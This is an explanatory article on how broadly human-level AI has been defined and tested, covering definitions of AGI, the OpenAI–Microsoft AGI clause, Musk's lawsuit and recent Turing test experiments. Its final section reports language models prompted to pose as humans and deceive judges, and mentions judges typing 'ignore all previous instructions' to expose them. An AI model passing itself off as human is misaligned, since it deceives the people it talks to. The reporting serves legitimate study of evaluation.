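# How to Define and Test Broadly Human-Level AI

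## What human-level AI means and why language and common sense became its tests

Broadly human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), does about as well as a capable adult across the wide range of cognitive tasks, not only selected ones. This is a working definition, because the field has no standard one. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complain that there is still no clear framework for measuring how close a system has come to AGI. People also set the bar for AGI in different places, so saying that a system "is AGI" conveys little unless the speaker defines the term.

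The working meaning of human-level AI combines breadth (how many kinds of task a system can take on) with level (how well it does them), and a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman, but only at arithmetic. Large language models, which engineers train first to predict text and then to answer and act, began with breadth but little skill. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, holds that the first of them were already general, though barely articulate, as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026). A capable adult has both breadth and level, and so is a convenient yardstick, though not necessarily the upper limit of intelligence.

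### From a conversation to a name

The idea of testing a machine by talking to it is older than any of these terms. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll would settle it, which he thought absurd. He therefore replaced the question with a game, now known as the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. Turing wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual abilities, and using text kept looks, voice and strength from affecting the judgment.

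John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, observed in *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) that programmers were getting machines to solve problems that demand high intelligence in people, yet no program could do verbal reasoning so simple that practically anyone can do it. He proposed a program called the advice taker to do such reasoning. Its users would give it sentences in a formal language, probably a part of the predicate calculus (a logical notation for objects and the relations between them), and the program would draw immediate conclusions from its list of sentences. Some conclusions would be statements and others would be commands, which the program would carry out, for instance by printing a sentence or starting the deduction again. People could improve its behaviour just by telling it more, and they would need to know little or nothing about how it worked inside.

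McCarthy also defined success, writing that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. Suppose someone hears that a friend left a tub of ice cream on the kitchen table and went away for the weekend. The listener can infer that the ice cream melted and that the friend did not mean to leave it there. A program that met McCarthy's definition would reach the same conclusions.

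This description is good, but it is not yet a test, because "sufficiently wide" is not quantified and two people could watch the same program and disagree about whether it had passed. The description also presupposes knowledge that somebody has to put into the machine beforehand. Common sense, as the term is now generally understood, includes both the everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes that adults use without being told, and the ability to apply it.

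*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes how, after many attempts at broadly human-level AI, researchers largely settled for systems that match or beat people at one specific task but cannot transfer the skill to another. Its classic example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do little else without substantial reprogramming.

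The broad goal was named "artificial general intelligence" twice. Writing about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They could also be used in "any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Burnell and colleagues credit Gubrud with the first use of the term, but they omit "industrial or military" when they quote him, which makes his definition sound more academic than it was.

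The second coinage came from a search for a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful AI under the provisional title "Real AI". He knew that title was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date it to 2001 and say that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel preferred the phrase to "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used that term for a claim about machines having minds. But he had doubts about the word "general", since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

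Legg's phrase also came with a different standard. The book required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Gubrud had cared whether a machine could replace a person at work, and had not required self-understanding or self-control. The term has therefore been ambiguous almost from the start, and it has become more so. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious. Musser writes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

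### Why conversation, and why common sense

Turing trusted conversation as a test because he thought questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour the judge chose. His sample interrogation asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness declines to write the sonnet and, after half a minute, gives a sum that is wrong by a hundred, an error a person might well make. A machine could not rely on one speciality if the judge could change the subject at will, so fluent conversation seemed to require every other ability.

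Turing also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". The examiner tests understanding by asking follow-up questions. In Turing's example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". When the writer answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day.

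Agüera y Arcas still makes a version of this argument, calling language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word in a passage, a system needs grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, and once it has both, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. But brain damage can take away a person's ability to speak or understand words while leaving them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. If language and reasoning are separable in people, a machine might also have much of one and little of the other. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models show no such clean separation. He may be right, but his argument would still only support a claim about breadth, leaving open whether the system does any of those things as well as an adult.

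Common sense became a criterion because famous programs lacked it. In early 2011 Watson, IBM's question-answering system, beat two all-time champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Adams and colleagues say it also missed a question that any frequent flyer in the United States could have answered, because Watson had never been to Chicago's two airports, O'Hare and Midway. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to move it into insurance or call-centre work, which Adams and colleagues liken to performing brain surgery on a person before each new sort of task. They conclude that such systems lack the common sense of a typical five-year-old child, let alone that of an educated adult.

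The airport question is not an ideal example, since the layout of Chicago's airports is closer to general knowledge than to common sense, and the comparison to a five-year-old is not a measurement. The miss was memorable because it showed how uneven Watson's abilities were. Researchers now call a system *jagged* when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem no harder, and Watson was an early public case.

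Another reason to test common sense deliberately is that ordinary exams leave it out, since their writers can assume that anyone taking one has it. Davis therefore argues in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in an OECD volume, that doing well in an exam is fairly good evidence that a person has the skills in question, but unreliable evidence that a machine does. His example is a program that can answer a school science question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but can't answer whether it is possible to fold a watermelon.

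Davis also gives an example of fluent writing that lacks common sense. He and Gary Marcus gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, the opening of a story in which someone at a party stirs sugar into lemonade with a cigarette. This turns out to be a bad idea, and GPT-3 had to supply the reason. It wrote, in perfectly grammatical English, that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and that "he" then decided to start a cremation association, which now has 145 locations. GPT-3 is long out of date, and its mistakes are not evidence about the models of 2026. But a test of grammar alone would have missed them, which is a good reason to test fluency and common sense separately.

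### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. A school spelling test is a benchmark because every pupil gets the same words and the teacher marks them all by the same rule.

A score means little on its own, so testers also want a *human baseline*, the score of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. A five-kilometre run in 27 minutes is slow for an athletics club but quick for an office outing, so anyone who calls it "above average" should say which group they mean. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. The same system could look a good deal weaker against a panel of specialists.

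*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on them may score well whether or not it has the ability being tested. Many of the better benchmarks are public, so their questions can easily end up in training data. Burnell and colleagues therefore ask for private, held-out tasks and for an independent party to audit the tasks and results.

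A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If a room of adults takes a spelling test for seven-year-olds, nearly everyone will get full marks, professional proofreaders and poor spellers alike. The result shows that the words were easy for this group, but telling the adults apart would take harder words.

The *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it tasks, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues compare this to a pupil who does better in an arithmetic exam with a calculator, and they concede that hardly anyone would say the calculator had made the pupil more intelligent. They still prefer to test the whole system, harness included, because companies often do not disclose their systems' inner parts and a score for the bare model would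 be a poor guide to how the product performs in use.

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is named after. A physics exam in a language that the pupil barely reads is partly a reading test. Davis describes a less obvious failure in SNLI, an AI dataset of paired English sentences. A program has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Programs did fairly well, and researchers took this as progress towards understanding the logic of texts. Later work showed that a program could get the answer with fair accuracy from the second sentence alone. The programs had learned the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the sentences, who often used a negation to create a contradiction. This is a serious danger for common-sense tests, because the wording of a question that seems to require knowledge of the world may give away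 the answer.

### Who needs a verdict

Contracts now depend on the meaning of "AGI". A deal between OpenAI and Microsoft in October 2025 depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, according to the *WIRED* article that Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI* excerpts. The parties to such a contract need a test that both accept before either has a reason to want a particular result. Forecasters who put a date on AGI need an event that someone can later check. Regulators have to deal with the subjective claims that vague terms invite, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the ambiguity could hinder responsible governance. Investors have the most money at stake, since by Musser's account the term has steered trillions of dollars. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra, each of these groups had to ask what the company meant by the term.

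Testers first have to write a definition that a system can pass or fail. They then test systems for language and common sense, and after that check the products in daily use, where people ask things that no test-writer thought of. The results will seldom all agree, so the testers need a rule for combining them into a verdict, and nobody can judge a company's claim without that verdict. The definition should come first because people who have already seen the scores can easily pick a standard that their favourite system has just met, or one that a rival's has just missed.

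## Writing a definition that a system can pass or fail

A definition of AGI has to specify which people to compare the system with, which tasks to set, how well the system must do on them, and under what conditions. Most published definitions leave some of this open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies at least three gaps in the definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks", which doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

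### Which people

Comparing a system with the typical adult best fits the ordinary meaning of "human-level", and typical adults are fairly easy to recruit for tests. But most adults cannot do most specialised tasks, such as drafting a will or reading an X-ray, so a system might beat them at both and still be of no use to a solicitor or a hospital. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, avoids this problem by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Its written English would be compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction changes the standard much more for rare skills than for common ones.

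Some researchers prefer to compare a system with a well-educated adult, which suits a test of all-round ability better than a test of any particular trade. An employer who wants to know whether a machine could take over a job will care more about how it compares with experts.

A definition that requires a machine to match the experts in every field at once sets a standard that no human has ever met. AI Impacts (2014) notes that a machine at least as good as a person at every skill would in practice be much better at many of them, and might strike people as "very super-human". "Human-level" is an odd name for such a machine, though it may still be the right thing to forecast or worry about.

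### Which tasks

A definition that requires "all work" includes plumbing, nursing and fruit-picking, so no system could meet it without good robots. Paid, or "economically valuable", work has the advantage that it can be measured in money. Morris and colleagues object that some things people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined economic value, though they concede that these can show up indirectly in a novel's sales or a chief executive's career. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, which has little to do with how well it thinks.

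Morris and colleagues recommend cognitive (non-physical) tasks. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, although they allow that a system might need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world. They do require metacognitive ability, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask a person for help.

Work at a computer is a still narrower category, and by far the easiest to test, because a tester can give the machine and the person the same files and the same screen. But it leaves out a lot of work that is mainly mental, such as calming an angry customer across a counter or keeping order in a class of seven-year-olds.

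Whatever kind of task the writer chooses, someone has to list specific tasks. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Morris and colleagues welcome the attempt but point out that while failing some of these tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, passing all five would not clearly show that it is one. The cooking task also brings back the requirement for a robot.

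### What pass mark

A definition is much harder to meet if it requires success at "every" task rather than "most" tasks. If the list has 100 tasks, a system that beats the chosen people at 60 of them passes under "most", but even 99 would not be enough under "every".

AI Impacts thinks a literal "every" is too strict. If a few diners insist on human waiters, machines cannot entirely take over the job of waiter, but that hardly matters. "Most" is too lenient, because it allows up to 49 failures of any kind. A jagged system could pass with no common sense if the list contained enough programming and translation.

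A definition also needs a standard for doing a task as well as a person. AI Impacts imagines an AI that replaces every hairdresser and gives slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If this AI doesn't count as human-level, machines could put everyone out of work without reaching human level. But if it does count, the standard moves towards "anything a buyer would rather have", which many ordinary machines already meet. The standard should also cover reliability. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models are already general, but Morris and colleagues reply that a model that can write code is not yet good enough if the code isn't reliably correct.

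A test can have a clear pass mark and still be a poor test. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1,000,000 within several months. People would rarely disagree about the result, but a narrow or lucky trading program might pass. Morris and colleagues also worry about what a system might do if profit were its only target.

### Under what conditions

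Cost is the condition people most often forget. AI Impacts distinguishes two useful meanings of "human-level" for an AI that can do what a person does, but at a cost of ten billion dollars a year. Human-level *at any cost* is relevant to how the world will react to such a machine and whether it could cause great harm. Human-level *at human cost* is relevant to jobs and economic growth. Speed raises the same difficulty, since an early system might match a person's work but take far longer.

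A fair comparison gives the person and the machine the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, and records how often a human stepped in to correct the machine. A definition should also specify whether the system must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues prefer to require only ability, because laws, customs and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use.

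Choices like these can move a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which AI researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. They gave even odds of "full automation of labor" only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two events may sound much the same to a lay reader.

### Four definitions side by side

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison reports that he checked archived copies and found the definition of AGI unchanged since at least March 2019. AI Impacts gives the wording of "high-level machine intelligence" from the 2016 and 2022 expert surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, used a more demanding standard in *Experts and Superforecasters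 Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). This section paraphrases that standard and quotes the other three.

| Definition | Wording | People | Tasks | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "humans" | Economically valuable work | Better at most of it |
| High-level machine intelligence | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Human workers | Every task | Better and cheaper at all of them |
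| "Competent AGI" in Levels of AGI | "at least 50th percentile of skilled adults" | Adults who have the skill | Non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | The median, on most of them |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Professionals in each occupation | Mainly non-physical occupations | Above the 90th percentile in all of them |

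Under the survey definition, respondents should ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and should "think feasibility, not adoption".

"Competent AGI" is one cell in a grid whose rows are levels of performance and whose columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues wanted something like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, so that people could discuss progress without arguing over a single threshold.

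| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human" | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
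| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they placed the chatbots at level 1 overall. The grid is less dated than those models, which are long out of date, but near the bottom its comparison changes awkwardly from an unskilled person to the median skilled one. Everything between the two counts as "Emerging", which is a wide range of ability.

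### One system, four verdicts

Suppose a company builds a system that does better than most experts at every task a person can do at a computer. It costs more than those experts, and it cannot do physical work.

The system does not meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence because it costs too much. It would still fail if it were free, because "every task" includes laying bricks, which it cannot do.

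The system is probably a Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues do not require physical work or a low price, so it qualifies if computer tasks make up most cognitive tasks and it can learn new ones. It may even reach the Expert level, which requires performance at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. If experts are the top fifth of people with a given skill, the median expert is at that percentile, and a system that beats most experts is slightly above it.

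The system fails the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, though not because it lacks a body. It beats most professionals, but the definition requires it to beat the one at the 90th percentile. The definition also covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and some of these, such as teaching, involve a lot of work away from a screen.

It is unclear whether the system meets the charter's definition. Price doesn't matter, but someone has to decide how to measure "most economically valuable work". In a country where computer work takes up 40 per cent of paid hours and earns 60 per cent of wages, the system would outperform people at most of the work if the judge counted wages, but at less than half of it if the judge counted hours. If the judge left out physical work, the system would outperform people at most of the work by either measure. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI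 did not mean to include robotics, since it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The judge would also have to decide whether the system is "highly autonomous".

### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones, whose paper dates from June 2026, tries to compare definitions of AGI more systematically. The method is *design science*, a kind of research that builds a tool for a practical problem and then evaluates the tool. Here the tool is a set of criteria for judging whether a definition could settle a public dispute. Each definition gets a high, partial or low mark on five of them:

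- *Operationalizability*: the definition states a test, procedure or threshold that other people could reproduce. It scores low if nothing could count as failing.
- *Generality*: breadth is part of the definition, either through a range of domains that the author fixes in advance or through tasks for which the system could not prepare.
- *Explicitness on autonomy*: the author states whether the system must act on its own. Either answer will do, but silence scores low.
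- *Reference standard*: the author specifies the people, or some other standard, precisely enough to test against.
- *Procedural stability*: the threshold is in place before the results, revisions apply only to later results, and people can still interpret old scores.

Aguilera Briones groups definitions by what they measure and scores one example from each group. The "performance" example is a composite of common claims, because no single person had proposed it in that form.

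| Family and example | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Yardstick | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels: the Levels of AGI grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric: matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
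| Learning: picks up unfamiliar skills efficiently, as measured by the ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that nobody can or should settle on one definition, scores low on the first criterion and gets no marks on the others.

The OpenAI charter gets a row of partials because it names workers as the comparison without saying how good they are or what they cost, and requires autonomy without saying how anyone would check for it. The Levels of AGI grid loses marks because it comes with a description of what a future set of tests should look like, but no actual tests. No definition scores high on stability, which is worrying for anyone who plans to write one into a law or a contract.

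Aguilera Briones then tests a common argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The argument takes its comparison with a well-educated adult from a demanding definition but applies the test from a lenient one. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the systems could qualify as AGI only under the performance family of definitions, and only if everyone accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. They did not qualify under the psychometric and learning families, and they ranked as "Emerging" on the Levels of AGI grid. Under the economic family, the question could not be settled without evidence that machines were broadly replacing workers.

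These scores need careful handling because Aguilera Briones chose, grouped and marked the definitions alone, and admits that nobody has checked whether other people would give the same marks. A second marker could reasonably lower the psychometric definition's test mark from "high" to "partial", for example. Under the paper's rules, a definition gets only a partial mark for its test if it leaves open how to add up the results, and Aguilera Briones lists this among the unsettled matters in the notes on the psychometric definition's stability.

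The scores measure how useful a definition is for reaching a public verdict, not whether it is true or captures intelligence. A safety team that wants an early warning might rightly prefer a vaguer definition that triggers too soon. The evidence stops in 2025, so the verdicts do not apply to the systems of late 2026. High-level machine intelligence has no score because Aguilera Briones treats it as a relative of the charter definition that would need separate scores for autonomy and stability.

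The criteria are still a helpful checklist. A definition meant to satisfy all five might read as follows. An independent body chooses 200 non-physical tasks from a published list of fields and keeps them sealed. A system passes if it does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill on 180 of them. It must work alone from written instructions, with the same tools and time limits as the people, but there is no limit on cost. Any change to the rules applies only to systems tested afterwards. The numbers are arbitrary, and a critic could dispute the choice of fields, but two people could run this test and agree on the result.

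### Who applies the definition

Even with a good definition, someone has to decide whether a system meets it. Aguilera Briones therefore adds an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rules. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft shows why these questions matter. The two companies tied money to the arrival of AGI and then had to work out who would announce it.

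In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the arrangement Willison describes, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. OpenAI's charter defined AGI but didn't specify who would decide whether a system met the definition. According to Aguilera Briones, who relies on public reporting, OpenAI would make the first determination, in practice through its board. So the company making that decision stood to regain control of its technology if it found that AGI had arrived.

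A later version used a dollar figure. According to a summary quoted by Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 on an undisclosed agreement from the previous year. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

An accountant could not settle whether a system met this condition, because the reported requirement was the *ability* to generate the profit, which somebody would have had to judge in advance. The condition also has very little to do with intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a narrow product that everyone needs, while the expensive system in the example above might earn nothing because customers could hire the experts for less.

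The companies brought in outsiders in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now verify the declaration. A good deal depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its Azure cloud service as host for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
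- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Its rights to models and products, on the other hand, would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The panel was an improvement, because OpenAI could no longer both make the claim and certify it. But the announcement did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, and it gave no definition for them to apply. The panel would check a declaration by OpenAI, and the announcement described no way for Microsoft or anyone else to start the process, so OpenAI could wait until a declaration suited it.

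The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were still the ones deciding. It also reported a conversation in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, discussed their goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came. That may be sensible for managing a laboratory, but the stability criterion should rule out a pass mark that its author sets on the day of the result.

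In February 2026, the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, according to a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026). Microsoft (2026) announced further changes to the deal on 27 April. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI.

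The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and a press report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, calls the phrase about technology progress an "apparent reference" to it. They are probably right that AGI no longer affects the payments. Aguilera Briones is more cautious, noting that the companies have not explained their reasons or said whether the panel still has any function. In the published terms, at least, calendar dates and a cap have replaced AGI, and no expert panel is needed to determine whether 2030 has ended.

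### The question in court

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and invested $38 million in its early years, tried to get a court to apply the definition when he sued the company in California in February 2024. His complaint said that "on information and belief, GPT-4 is an AGI algorithm", as The Decoder reported. Lawyers use "on information and belief" for claims that their client believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, and if it was AGI, it fell outside the exclusive licence that Microsoft had held since September 2020. Musk asked for a "judicial determination" to that effect, according to Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI*.

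He repeated the request in a federal suit against OpenAI, by then his rival, that August. The complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, claims that GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation language models are also AGI, and records that the defendants denied it.

To decide the point, a court would have had to choose a definition, and the choice would have greatly affected the outcome. Musk claimed in his 2024 complaint that GPT-4 was better at reasoning than the average human. That is a claim about performance, with a low bar and a narrow range of tasks. Under OpenAI's charter, he would have needed to show that GPT-4 was highly autonomous and outperformed people at most economically valuable work, which would have been very hard to do in 2024. "Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI", and lawyers could have disputed whether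 "Emerging" meant that it was not yet AGI.

The court did not rule on whether GPT-4, or any other model, was AGI. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that the trial ended without reaching the merits, and in early December 2026 Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* still gave lateness as the reason Musk had lost.

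## Testing fluent language in conversation

The Turing test is still the best-known test of a machine's language. Turing left many of the details open, so anyone who runs one has to choose the participants, the conditions and the pass mark, much as anyone defining human-level AI does.

### Running the test

In Turing's *three-party* form, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that there is one of each. Many experimenters use a simpler *two-party* form, in which the judge talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. The two-party form is easier for the machine because the judge has no person to compare it with, and because a judge who calls every witness human will always pass the machine.

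The usual measure is the *win rate*, the share of games in which the judge takes the machine for the human. In the three-party form, a judge who guesses would produce an average win rate of 50 per cent. Turing predicted that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Some people have since treated this prediction as a pass mark, which means a win rate of 30 per cent. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed on that basis. The Daily Dot reported that it convinced judges it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The character helped, since people don't expect perfect English or wide knowledge from such a boy.

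A pass mark of 50 per cent is stricter, but bored judges who pick at random will give every machine about 50 per cent, however bad it is. Experimenters therefore include a weak program that attentive judges ought to recognise as a machine. If the judges fail to do so, their verdicts on the better machines are unreliable too.

The tester also has to decide how long the conversation lasts, who the judges are, and how they are rewarded for being right. The model needs instructions to pose as a human, because most chatbots will otherwise say they are AIs. It also needs a delay before each message, since no person can type a paragraph in a second.

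### The Jones and Bergen experiments

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two three-party experiments at the University of California San Diego. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge chatted in two side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then picked the human. After exclusions, 1,023 rounds remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

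The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a weak control. The basic prompt told a language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also included recent news and the instructions that the human players had seen. A longer *persona prompt* told the model to behave like a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study, so the results show how well a model can do with a well-chosen prompt, and it might do worse with a typical one.

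| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

The 73 per cent is 185 wins in 254 games. The standard error of a proportion *p* over *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is √(0.728 × 0.272/254), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 67 to 78 per cent. If every judge had tossed a coin, the win rate would have had a 95 per cent chance of falling between about 44 and 56 per cent, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the result.

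This calculation assumes that the games were independent. They nearly were, because no judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona more than once, although the same people served as human witnesses several times.

The pass mark deserves more suspicion because it is easier to meet in a small experiment. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent. It passed because the confidence interval, about 31 to 53 per cent, includes 50 per cent. The same win rate over 254 games would have been a clear failure. GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids this problem because its whole interval lies above 50 per cent.

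### What a win rate above 50 per cent means

A win rate of 73 per cent is a strange result for a test of whether people can tell two things apart, because judges would have picked each witness half the time if the two had been indistinguishable. The judges noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so a judge who always picked the witness that seemed less human would have been right in almost three games out of four.

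Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform people at this test, and that if one does, the experiment was run incorrectly. They were discussing an earlier two-party study by the same pair, but the objection applies here too.

Jones and Bergen have a better explanation. Judges can't measure humanlikeness directly, so they compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AIs write. A machine can match a judge's idea of a human more closely than a random stranger does, just as some people would beat others if both witnesses were human. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

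This also explains why the persona mattered. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without it, yet its win rate rose from 36 per cent without the persona to 73 per cent with it. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by displaying knowledge. He also suspects that they are better at appearing human than at working out for themselves how to do so.

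Jones and Bergen point out that every program needs some instructions, and ELIZA consists of little else, so it would be unfair to call the persona cheating. But any report of the result should include the prompt, because GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test with one prompt and, among the students at least, did not pass with another.

The judges' questions are further evidence of what the test measured. Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned the witness's style of writing most often. One of the most reliable reasons for calling a witness human was that it didn't know something. The judges who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, but there were few of them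 and they may have been better judges anyway.

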